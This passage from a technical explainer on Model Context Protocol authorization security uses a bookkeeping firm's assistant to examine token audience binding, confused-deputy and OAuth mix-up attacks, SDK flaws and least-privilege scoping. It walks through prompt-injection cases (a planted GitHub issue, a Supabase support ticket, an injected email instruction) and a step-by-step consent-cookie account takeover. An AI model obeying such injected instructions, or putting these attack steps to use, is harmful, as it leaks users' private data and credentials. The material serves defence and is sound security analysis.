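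The firm should use one of the better models, because an attacker's crude instruction will probably fail against a current leading model. But the host would still rely on the model's judgement to protect 20,000 messages, with no firm limit on the damage when that judgement fails.

### What isolation costs

A host could instead prevent data from one server from reaching another. Maloyan and Namiot measured the drawbacks of this in a study with 847 attack scenarios and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They compared three settings for attacks that cross from one server to another.

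| Data flow between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only after the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict isolation stopped most attacks, but the assistant completed about a third fewer tasks. Asking the user for confirmation reduced task completion far less and halved the attacks' success rate. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that this result assumes users read the prompts carefully. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which gives little reason to expect that users will. A written instruction to the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation helped less, lowering the attacks' success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%.

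The researchers also propose AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that adds signed certificates, authenticated messages and labels of origin. They report that it cut the success rate of attacks across servers to 8.7%. But AttestMCP prompts the user by default, and their own comparison gives 31.7% for that setting and 8.7% only for strict isolation. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence for the default version.

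The attack success rate also rose with the number of servers, from 47.8% with a single, compromised server to 78.3% with five servers, one of which was compromised. These percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the increase makes sense because each added server gives a misled model more tools to misuse.

Maloyan and Namiot's comparison between MCP and direct calls to the same tools is harder to interpret. Attacks across servers succeeded in 19.7% of cases without MCP and 61.3% with it, although the attack texts were the same. It isn't clear why the message format would make such a difference if the model read the same text both times. The researchers attribute the gap to attacks that are impossible with only one server, so the comparison may partly reflect the number of servers.

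The firm couldn't use strict isolation because it needs a host that lets an invoice pass from the mailbox to the converter but keeps the rest of the mailbox private from it. Information-flow control, which labels data and enforces rules on where it may go, is one way to do this without relying on the model's judgement.

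## Which service a token is meant for

When text from the converter leads the assistant to forward the firm's mail, the mail token stays inside the host. But if a token or login code reaches the wrong party, an attacker doesn't need to mislead a model. Most of MCP's authorization rules since June 2025 address this risk by tying each token to one service and each login to one authorization server.

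### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed a company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write in the system directory that held the billing file, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

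The compiler worked as its programmers intended. It had its own permissions as well as the user's, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which combine the name of a thing with the permission to use it. The same fault appears in several places around a tool server.

| Deputy | Its legitimate authority | How an outsider uses it |
|---|---|---|
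| Hardy's compiler | Writing in the system directory | Enters the name of the billing file |
| The assistant | The bookkeeper's mail token | Supplies text that the model follows |
| A service that accepts other services' tokens | Access to its users' data | Presents a token that a user gave to another service |
| A tool server that logs in at another company | The user's earlier consent | Starts a new login that reuses the consent |
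| The assistant's client during a login | Login codes and a client secret | Supplies a false address to send them to |

Only the assistant's case depends on a language model's judgement. Ordinary program code can prevent the others.

### Binding a token to its audience

Suppose the mail provider and the converter's vendor both use the login service at `login.example.com`. The assistant sends its converter token with every request to the converter, so the attacker who controls the converter receives it. If the mail server accepted any valid token from that login service, the attacker could use the converter token to read the bookkeeper's mail.

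Audience binding prevents this. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, it works as follows:

1. When the client opens the login page, it puts the converter's address in the `resource` parameter, as `resource=https%3A%2F%2Fconverter.example.com%2Fmcp`.
2. The client sends the same `resource` value again when it exchanges the login code for a token.
3. The login service writes the address into the token's audience field, `aud`, and signs the token.
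4. The client sends the token only to the converter.
5. Any server that receives the token checks that it is genuine and current, and compares `aud` with its own address. If they differ, the server must refuse the request.

Many login services issue tokens as signed JSON, which a server can check with the login service's public key. Without its signature, the converter's token might look like this:

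```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "bookkeeper-17",
  "aud": "https://converter.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "read write",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the login service that issued the token, `sub` identifies the user, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The two servers respond to this token differently.

| Server | Its own address | Match with `aud` | Response |
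|---|---|---|---|
| Converter | `https://converter.example.com/mcp` | Yes | Accepts the token |
| Mail server | `https://mail.example.com/mcp` | No | Refuses it with status code 401 |

The scope would not have stopped the attacker, because two services can easily use the same scope names, such as `read` and `write`. The mail server's own check protects the mail, so an attacker gains nothing by removing the check from the converter. However, the mail loses this protection if the mail server's operator leaves out the server's check.

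According to the login-software company WorkOS (2026), developers still widely omit both the `resource` parameter and the server's audience check, although the parameter has been mandatory since June 2025. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* also notes that binding a token to a service works only when the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the parameter regardless, but an authorization server that ignores it may issue tokens with a general audience or none. A tool server that checks the audience would then refuse its legitimate users, and its operator may be tempted to switch the check off.

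A login component can also give a token the wrong audience. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes such a flaw in FastMCP, a framework for building tool servers. Even when the client followed the rules and requested a token for a specific address, FastMCP's login component ignored that address and issued every token for a base address set at startup. A token that a user obtained for one server could therefore work at another.

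### Why a server may not pass a token on

The converter needs a separate token to access the accounting system. Forwarding the token it receives from the assistant would be simplest, but MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough.

With passthrough, the bookkeeper would log in only once, and the vendor would not have to store an accounting credential for months. But either the accounting system would have to accept a token that its login service had not issued for it, or the assistant would have to send the converter a token for the accounting system. In the second case, the attacker would receive a working accounting token with every call, so the firm would gain little from the vendor not storing one.

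The Model Context Protocol's security guidance adds that passthrough weakens controls on both sides. The accounting system's logs may show the assistant as the caller when the request came from the converter, which makes incidents harder to investigate. Limits on how often each client may call can fail for the same reason. If the converter forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can use it as a relay to extract data.

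With separate tokens, the accounting system can recognise the converter and cut off its access without affecting the firm's other programs.

### The consent-cookie attack

Some tool servers act as proxies. Instead of running a complete login of their own, they send the user to another company's login page and then issue their own token. Suppose the vendor had built the converter this way, and that four things were true:

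- The converter uses one fixed client ID at the accounting system for all its customers.
- Any program can register itself as an OAuth client of the converter.
- The accounting system's login page remembers consent with a cookie in the user's browser.
- The converter doesn't ask users which client they want to let in.

An attacker could then get into the bookkeeper's account without controlling the converter:

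1. On the first day, the bookkeeper approves the converter at the accounting system, and the login page sets its cookie.
2. The attacker registers a program as a new client of the converter and gives an address under the attacker's control as the place to send login codes.
3. The attacker sends the bookkeeper a link that starts a login for that program.
4. The bookkeeper clicks it. The converter forwards the browser to the accounting system under its fixed client ID, and the login page finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
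5. The converter sends its own login code to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a converter token and can now call `convert_invoice` as the bookkeeper.

The converter is the confused deputy, because it applies the consent the bookkeeper gave for one client to another. Audience binding doesn't help, since the attacker's token is meant for the converter. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) doesn't help either. It lets a client prove that it began the login it is completing, and in this attack the attacker's program did begin the login.

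The converter can prevent this by asking for consent separately for each client. It keeps a list of the clients each user has approved. If a client is not on the list, then before forwarding the user to the accounting system, the converter must display a page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. It must also check that this address exactly matches the one the client registered.

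The converter also has to check that the person who returns from the login is the one who consented. After consent, it stores a random value in the user's browser, and it accepts the returning login only if the same value comes with it. Mondoo's *GHSA-rww4-4w9c-7733* describes a FastMCP flaw that shows why. An attacker could start a login, approve the consent page and copy the GitHub address that came next. GitHub skips its own consent page for clients that a user has already authorised, so a victim who opened the copied address could complete the attacker's login without seeing a consent page.

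These attacks have worked against real products. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) described the problem in June. In July and August, Obsidian Security reported account takeovers of this kind to several vendors, who fixed them in late September (*When MCP Meets OAuth*). A month later, GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) listed a similar flaw in servers that use Microsoft's Entra ID for logins. Entra ID doesn't let clients register themselves, so a FastMCP server has to stand between them and Microsoft, which creates the risk.

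Consent for each client still relies on the user's attention, and an attacker can give a program a familiar name. The preferred way for an MCP client to identify itself is now a web address that leads to a document about the client (a Client ID Metadata Document). An attacker would then normally need control of a well-known assistant's domain to pose as that assistant. But if a client receives its codes on the user's own computer, another program on that computer can claim the same identity, so the maintainers advise login services to show an extra warning in this case.

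### How the client learns where to log in

A client relies on the tool server to find out where to log in. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the tool server lists one or more authorization servers. The client picks one and fetches that server's metadata, a file with the addresses of the login page and the token endpoint, where clients exchange codes for tokens. The file also contains the issuer identifier, a web address that identifies the authorization server (Jones, 2018, *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Metadata*).

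An honest server has good reason to make this choice because it knows whose tokens it accepts. A hostile converter can use the same choice for a mix-up attack, in which a client sends one login service a code that came from another. The converter names a login service that the attacker runs, and that service's metadata lists the mail provider's real login page with a token endpoint the attacker controls. The bookkeeper sees the real page at the right address and logs in, and the client then sends the code to the attacker.

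The July 2026 revision requires two checks against this. In the metadata check, the client compares the issuer identifier in the file with the address it used to find the file. If a file from `attacker.example` contains the issuer `honest.example`, the client must reject it. The attacker can get past this check by listing `attacker.example` as the issuer.

The reply check covers that case. The client records the issuer before it opens the browser. A login service that follows the standard known as RFC 9207 adds its identifier, `iss`, to the reply that carries the code. If the reply comes from the mail provider's login service but the client recorded the attacker's, the client discards the code. The Model Context Protocol's rules distinguish four cases:

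| Metadata announces `iss` | Reply contains `iss` | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the reply |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues the login |

The last row leaves a gap because, in a mix-up attack, the attacker writes the metadata and can leave out the announcement. The client is then safe only if the honest login service includes `iss` in its replies, which the specification recommends but does not yet require.

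Lauber (2026) proposed the rule in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, which explains that many login services don't send the parameter yet. The other standard defence is for the client to receive each login service's replies at a different address. Lauber rejected it because a client's metadata document is fixed and can't list an address for every login service the client might use. The specification's maintainers expect a later revision to make `iss` mandatory.

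### The Python SDK flaw of September 2026

The official Python SDK did not always make these checks. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported that a malicious server could therefore direct the client to a false login service, or supply metadata that named the user's real login service but contained the attacker's token endpoint. The client would then send the attacker the authorization code, the PKCE proof key and its client secret, which is the password an application uses to identify itself to a login service.

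PKCE did not help because the client sent the proof key to the attacker. At the start of a login, the client generates this key, a random value, and sends the login service only a hash of it. It reveals the key itself when it redeems the code. A thief who intercepts only the code can't use it, because the real login service also requires the key. The SDK sent the code and the key to the attacker in the same request, so the attacker could redeem the code at the real service.

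The security company Cycode, which reported the flaw, ran the whole exchange in a test and obtained a working token with all the application's permissions. In an interactive login, a person still has to approve the request, but the approval page is genuine. Programs that log in without a person present skip this approval, and for them the maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for interactive logins. Their client secret also keeps working until someone changes it. Audience binding helps little here, because an attacker with the secret can request a token for any service the application can access.

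The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. It did not affect servers built with the SDK, clients of local servers, or clients that attach tokens obtained in some other way. The maintainers released fixed versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 on 7 September. In these versions, the client works out which login service to expect before it fetches any metadata, and rejects metadata that names a different one.

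For some applications, upgrading is not enough. The SDK handles logins through components called providers, and they need different steps after the upgrade.

| Provider | Further step |
|---|---|
| `OAuthClientProvider` | None in the code |
| `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` | Name the login service with `issuer=` |
| `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` | Name the login service with `issuer=` |
| `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` (deprecated) | Switch to one of the two providers that accept `issuer=` |

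The two providers that need `issuer=` serve programs that received their credentials in advance. The SDK has no record of which login service issued those credentials, so the developer has to supply it:

```python
provider = ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider(
    server_url="https://converter.example.com/mcp",
    storage=token_storage,
    client_id="firm-assistant",
    client_secret=secret,
    issuer="https://login.example.com",
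)
```

Without the `issuer=` argument, the client still uses whichever login service the tool server leads it to. For these providers, the maintainers warn in their advisory that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". Version 1.30.0 of the SDK includes a warning about this, but it is easy to miss because Python hides it by default. The argument will become compulsory in version 3.0, according to *client_credentials*, a page of the Model Context Protocol's SDK documentation.

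Developers should also clear stored client registrations once after upgrading, because older ones are not tied to a particular login service. Anyone whose client may have connected to an untrusted server should change the client's secret and revoke the client's tokens.

Earlier in 2026, before the fix, a security tester writing as Elliot Belt published *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, which described how false metadata could redirect the code, the proof key and the secret. Belt had reported the weakness to Anthropic, which confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate of a known issue. Belt proposed several checks, including one requiring every address in the metadata to be on the same host as the issuer. This check would have stopped the attack that uses a genuine login page, but it would also have rejected Google, whose login page and token endpoint are on different hosts.

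The flaw survived even in a version that already had the reply check. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026), a compatibility review from late July, listed that version as the only client in its comparison that validated the issuer. Its companion page, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026), found no issuer validation in the older line. The flaw probably survived because the check only compares the reply with the issuer the client recorded. If the client accepts attacker metadata that names the honest service as the issuer, the honest service's reply passes the check, and the client still sends the code to the attacker's token endpoint. A login without a person has no browser reply to check.

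### Other addresses that a server supplies

The SDK acted on an address from a tool server without checking it, and other programs have made the same mistake with different results. One is `mcp-remote`, which lets hosts that support only local servers connect to remote ones. In versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, a malicious server could hide a command in the address of the login page, and the user's computer ran the command when `mcp-remote` tried to open the page. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in July 2025, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. MCP's guidance now forbids clients from opening such addresses through a command shell and requires them to reject anything other than a web address.

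A server can also supply an address inside the client's own network. If the client runs on a cloud provider's machines, the address might belong to an internal service that hands out the machine's credentials. The maintainers advise clients to block private addresses and apply the same check to redirects, because a harmless-looking address can forward the client to an internal one. Checking a domain name once isn't always enough, since its owner can point it to a different machine right after the check.

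Another flaw in the Python SDK involved redirects. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* reports that affected versions followed a tool server's redirect to any host and sent custom headers there, which may contain an API key. Such errors are common. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports login flaws that affected most mainstream clients, including VS Code, Windsurf and Google's Gemini CLI.

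### How the authorization rules changed

Much of this protection is recent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the July 2026 revision as the protocol's fifth release, and every release after the first changed how clients log in.

| Revision | Changes in authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules |
| March 2025 | Optional framework based on OAuth 2.1; clients can fall back on default login addresses at the tool server |
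| June 2025 | Tool servers must name their authorization server; default addresses removed; clients must send the `resource` parameter and servers must check the audience |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a metadata document; support for OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth; clients can request further permissions when they need them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check `iss` when a reply contains it; stored client credentials belong to one authorization server; self-registration of clients deprecated; clearer rules for refresh tokens and added permissions |

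The June 2025 revision made login discovery compulsory. Clients could previously fall back on fixed addresses such as `/authorize`, as the login-software company Descope explains. The change let a tool server rely on an established login service instead of running its own, but it also required every client to follow the tool server's directions to a login service. The issuer checks were added more than a year later.

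The July 2026 changes to the Model Context Protocol also require a client to store its credentials under the identifier of the login service that issued them, and forbid it from using them at another. If the converter names a new login service, the client has to register again there and can't send it the old secret.

Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that OAuth deployments have used all of these measures for years. But an ordinary application typically deals with a few login services that its developer chose, while an assistant may deal with one for every server its user adds. A check that an ordinary application could omit without much risk is therefore essential in an MCP client.

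### Binding state handles to a user

With sessions gone, the converter might track a batch of invoices with the handle `batch-7f3a`, which the assistant sends back with each later call. Another customer who learned this handle could try to open the firm's batch. Audience binding would not prevent this, because that customer's token would have the correct audience.

MCP's maintainers therefore recommend that the server store the batch under both the user's identity and the handle, for example as `bookkeeper-17:batch-7f3a`. The server takes the identity from the token it has verified, never from the tool's arguments. When the second customer sends the handle, the server looks for `customer-52:batch-7f3a` and finds nothing. Handles should also be random so that nobody can guess them.

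Sessions had the same weakness when servers didn't tie them to users. According to GitLab's *HTTP transports serve session requests without verifying the authenticated principal* (2026), the Python SDK let anyone who knew a session's identifier send messages in that session with any valid token. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) notes that the identifiers were random, so an attacker had to find one elsewhere, such as in a log. Version 1.27.2 fixed the flaw by recording who had created each session. Where possible, the record also includes the login service, because two services may give different people the same user ID.

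Handles are more exposed than session identifiers were. The client sent a session identifier in a technical header, which the model did not need to read, whereas a handle is an ordinary tool argument that the model has to read and write out again. Text from another server could lead the model to include the handle in a message or a call to a different tool. Kale makes a similar point about long-running tasks, which a server must now assign to a user because it no longer has a connection to assign them to.

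### Correct tokens in the wrong hands

Suppose every party in the firm's case had followed all these rules. The assistant checked the issuer, the converter never forwarded a token, and the accounting system verified the audience of every request. In the fourth month, the attacker could still have posted a false invoice with the converter's accounting token. The accounting system's own login service issued that token for that system with the bookkeeper's consent, so none of the checks would have blocked the request.

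Audience binding restricts where a server can use a token but does not limit its actions there. Tigera, a network security company, makes the same criticism of the July 2026 revision in *MCP's Auth Hardening*. OAuth determines whether a client gets a token for a server, but not whether a particular agent should make a specific call with specific arguments. Two hundred agents in one host may also share a single client identity, so a log can show which host made a call but not which agent.

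The firm can still reduce the damage by giving the converter a token that only allows it to create draft entries and that expires within an hour.

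## How much a token permits

The converter can receive a token limited to draft entries only if the accounting system offers one. Many services offer only a few broad scopes, so a customer who wants to allow one action must also allow dozens of others. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. This is difficult with agents, partly because the available scopes are often too broad and partly because nobody knows the task in advance.

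### Why agents receive too much authority

Services write one set of scopes for all their customers. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compared the scopes that Google and Microsoft publish with the operations each one allows. For example, a program that only needs to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can sensibly request either of two scopes. One allows 286 operations, some of which change data, and the other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. Both allow hundreds of operations that the program doesn't need.

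Tools, like tokens, can grant broad access. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that the official server for Snowflake, a data warehouse, offered a tool that runs any database query. Anyone who is allowed to call that tool can do whatever the server's database account can do.

Users also give consent before the agent has a task. When the bookkeeper connected the code-hosting server, nobody knew whether the assistant would read one script or edit several projects, and a broad approval avoided interruptions later. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes the same habit in companies, where agents typically receive a fixed set of credentials at configuration that covers every tool the role might need.

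Some clients request more permissions than their tools can use. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the smallest set their tools needed, and found that six connectors requested more than that.

| Connector | Operations the requested permissions allow | Operations the smallest sufficient set allows |
|---|---|---|
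| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised read-only functions, but their permissions allowed changing and deleting emails and events. These connectors may have changed since 2025. Excessive permissions also predate AI agents. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study by Dimova and colleagues in which 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web requested unnecessary scopes.

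An authorization rule in the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) can have the same effect. If a tool server refuses a request without listing the scopes the client needs, the rule directs the client to request every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client can't know what one server's scopes mean, so the login service and the user should decide which scopes to grant during consent. This expects users to narrow down a list that the client couldn't interpret. The published list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires, and MCP's security guidance lists publishing every scope as a common mistake. When a server makes that mistake, a client that follows the rule requests full access.

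Permissions also accumulate. Shen and colleagues point out that servers request more scopes when developers add features, and nobody reduces them when a feature disappears. Refresh tokens then let the access continue after the task ends. Tabata explains that agents need these tokens because an agent may continue working, and discover that it needs further permissions, long after the user's last involvement. The July 2026 revision describes how a client can ask for a refresh token, though the login service decides whether to issue one. The revision doesn't tie the token's lifetime to any task.

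### Static keys and shared accounts

Scopes and expiry dates limit a token only if the server uses them. Many tool servers rely on static keys, which work until someone replaces them. Three surveys differ on how common static keys are.

| Survey | Sample | Static keys or tokens | OAuth | No login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, 2025 | 5,205 open-source projects | 53% | 8.5% | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 29% | 30.5% | 40.6% |
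| *Exposed by Design*, 2026 | 414 live remote servers | Not given separately | 8.2% | Not given separately |

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in projects' instruction files. These are mostly upstream credentials, such as a key that a server needs for a code host. The model couldn't classify the credentials of 26.4% of the servers, and Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells products for managing credentials. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined how clients log in to running servers. The OAuth shares they report still differ by a factor of almost four, so how researchers find and select servers probably affects the result a great deal. All three surveys count kinds of credentials, which don't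 show how much access a server has, since a static key may have much narrower permissions than an OAuth token.

Static keys are also easy to leak. For local servers, users often keep them in a configuration file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub projects that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which still worked. Anyone who copied a working one could use it from any computer.

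Some organisations give every employee the same key. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, all actions then appear in the logs under one identity, and replacing the key means updating everyone's settings. An employee who needs one database table may get access to all of them, because many servers can't give users different permissions.

Even a server with a separate credential for each user can use one user's credential for another caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that 46.4% of 6,137 servers either lacked authorization or reused an earlier authorization without checking who was calling. If a server logs in to a service once and stores the result, another program that can reach the server may be able to use the same access without logging in or stealing anything. The service can't detect this, because every request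 comes from the server's own account.

### Credentials that the server holds

The assistant's token for the converter and the converter's token for the accounting system can have different scopes. The assistant's token might allow only a call to `convert_invoice`, while the converter's token might allow the converter to read ten years of accounts, change supplier details and delete entries. The bookkeeper can see only the assistant's token in the assistant's settings.

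Such arrangements are common. Of 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test in full, 81 also acted as clients of another service. The sample isn't representative, because it includes only servers that let clients register automatically and that the researchers could log in to. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many upstream services don't support OAuth at all, so users have to give the tool server a long-term key.

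An attacker who takes over the server can use its upstream credentials without involving the assistant. If the vendor uses one service account for all its customers, the attacker can reach every customer's ledger, and the accounting system's logs show only the vendor's name. The firm should ask the vendor whether it holds a separate credential for each customer, and check in the accounting system what that credential permits.

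### Three cases in which scope set the damage

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack in which an issue, the kind of post people use to report bugs, was planted in a public repository and led the user's agent to leak data from a private one. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private data because the server worked with the user's own account. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers found no flaw in the server's code. They thought careful approval of each action would prevent the leak, but suspected that many users choose "always allow". A token limited to the public repository would have protected the private one even if the model had followed every instruction in the issue.

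In the Supabase demonstration, a support ticket contained the hostile text. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) reports that the developer's agent used the database's `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, the rules for who may read or change each row of a table. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how the injected instructions made the agent copy private data into a text field the attacker could see. If the agent had used an account subject to row-level security, it could have leaked only what that account could read. Read-only access would also have kept it from writing the data into the ticket.

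Drift, Salesloft's chat service for company websites, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. The attack did not involve MCP or require anyone to mislead a model. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

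Like the firm in the fourth month, Drift's customers had approved an integration that worked, and the attacker used the access they had given it. A chat service plausibly needs to look up and create contacts, but it probably doesn't need to export every support case.

### Excess authority in the firm's example

Suppose the assistant's code-hosting credential lets it read and write in all 40 repositories for 90 days, but its task is only to read one repository, which takes less than an hour. Multiplying the number of repositories, kinds of access and hours that the credential allows gives a rough measure of the excess.

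| Credential | Repositories | Kinds of access | Hours | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad but short-lived | 40 | 2 | 1 | 80 |
| Narrow but long-lived | 1 | 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| What the firm granted | 40 | 2 | 2,160 | 172,800 |

If the assistant repeats the task every week, it needs about thirteen one-hour tokens in 90 days, and the firm has still granted roughly 13,000 times as much access as the task requires.

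However, the product is a poor guide to which excess the firm should remove first. The broad one-hour credential has a much smaller product than the narrow 90-day one, but a thief with a working token can copy all 40 repositories in minutes, while the narrow credential exposes only one repository however long it lasts. A short lifetime mainly helps when someone finds the token later, for example in an old log. Write access only doubles the product, yet a changed billing script could make the firm send wrong invoices for months. The firm should therefore first limit the credential to reading one repository, then shorten its lifetime.

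### Asking for permissions as the need arises

MCP's main remedy is to start with few permissions and add more when a task requires them. Suppose the assistant's token allows only reading, and the bookkeeper asks it to correct a billing script. The code-hosting server refuses the call with a scope challenge:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://code.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
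    scope="files:write",
    error="insufficient_scope",
    error_description="Write permission required to edit this file"
```

The client then adds `files:write` to the scopes it already had and opens the login page. If the bookkeeper approves, the client receives a new token and tries the call again. The specification calls this step-up authorization. Servers should use one challenge to request every scope the current operation needs, because requesting them one at a time would make the user log in several times for a single edit.

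Step-up consent has an advantage over a permission screen on the first day, since the user sees the request while the reason for it is fresh. It can also expose an attack. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent with read-only access to a mailbox is asked to answer an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards, so the agent suddenly asks for full access. A careful user would notice, but the agent did need more than read-only access to send a reply, so the request doesn't look absurd.

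The `files:write` permission in the example is still coarse. It specifies an operation but not a repository, so the new token may allow changes in all 40. WorkOS also distinguishes step-up authorization from checking that a person is present. MCP's mechanism checks whether a token has enough scope, but it does not include the OAuth standard that lets a service require a fresh or stronger login.

Step-up authorization also has no matching process for removing permissions. When clients request new scopes, they should request all earlier ones too, so that they don't lose permissions they may need again. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when permissions only accumulate. In its simplest example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs one permission. The table counts the unneeded permissions available at each step.

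| How the agent receives permissions | Read | Change | Send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| As needed, with none removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For the current step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding permissions gradually halves the total, but by the last step the agent has as many unneeded permissions as if it had received them all at the start. The same was true in simulations of 12 longer workflows, where the average total was 26 when all permissions were granted at the start, 13 when they were added gradually and 0 when they expired after each step. A small model, Qwen2 7B, was also tested on a mail task that contained an injected instruction to send a second message after the approved one. The second message went out in all nine runs in which permissions persisted and in none of the three in which they expired after each step. In both tests the system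 was given each step's requirements in advance, which a real system would have to work out, so the results show how much expiry could help at best.

A client can partly make up for the missing step-down by requesting a narrower scope when it renews its access token. The assistant could then return to read-only access after correcting the script, but the refresh token would still have the full approved scope.

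Xu found that requesting permissions one step at a time rarely produces a larger total than planning the whole task. In at least 98.8% of 23,448 workflows generated from Google's published tables, the step-by-step method ended with a smallest sufficient set.

### More precise tokens

Several OAuth extensions address weaknesses in plain scopes. Rich Authorization Requests carry structured details of what a client wants to do, and token exchange represents who is acting for whom (*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, 2026).

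With Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), a client describes the access it wants in JSON. The converter could send the accounting system's login service this request:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "ledger_entry",
    "locations": ["https://ledger.example.com"],
    "actions": ["create_draft"],
    "identifier": "purchases-2026",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1000.00" }
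  }]
}
```

If the bookkeeper approved this, an attacker with the token could create false drafts of up to 1,000 euros each in one ledger, but couldn't delete entries or read other accounts. The firm can't set these limits by itself, because the accounting system would have to define the `ledger_entry` type and enforce every field, and the vendor would have to request the narrower permissions.

Token exchange (RFC 8693) could replace the credential that the converter stores for months. When the assistant calls `convert_invoice`, the converter presents the token it received to a login service and gets a different, short-lived one for the accounting system:

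```json
{
  "sub": "bookkeeper-17",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-converter" },
  "aud": "https://ledger.example.com",
  "scope": "drafts:create"
}
```

The `act` field shows that the converter is acting for the bookkeeper, so the accounting system can log both. Unlike in token passthrough, the new token has its own audience and can have a narrower scope. *AIP* (2026) points out that ordinary MCP tokens carry no such record of delegation, and that their holder can't narrow them without going back to the issuer.

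An attacker who controlled the converter could still request a ledger token whenever the assistant called, but would have no stored credential to use between calls. This arrangement requires the accounting system's login service to accept tokens from the login service that the converter uses. That is simple to set up inside one company, but between the vendor and an unrelated accounting provider it takes an agreement that a small firm can't bring about.

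A sender-bound token works only for the client it was issued to, so someone who finds the converter's token in a log can't use it. Under the DPoP standard (RFC 9449), the client creates a pair of keys, and the login service ties the token to the public one. For every request, the client uses its private key to sign a short statement naming the address and the time. The service that receives the request rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature.

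Binding a token to a private key helps less when the attacker controls the whole server, because the key is usually on the same machine. If the vendor keeps the key in separate hardware that signs requests but never reveals it, the attacker can misuse the token only while still inside the vendor's systems. In the Drift case, binding the tokens would have stopped an attacker who had copied only the tokens. MCP's core authorization rules don't require any of these three extensions.

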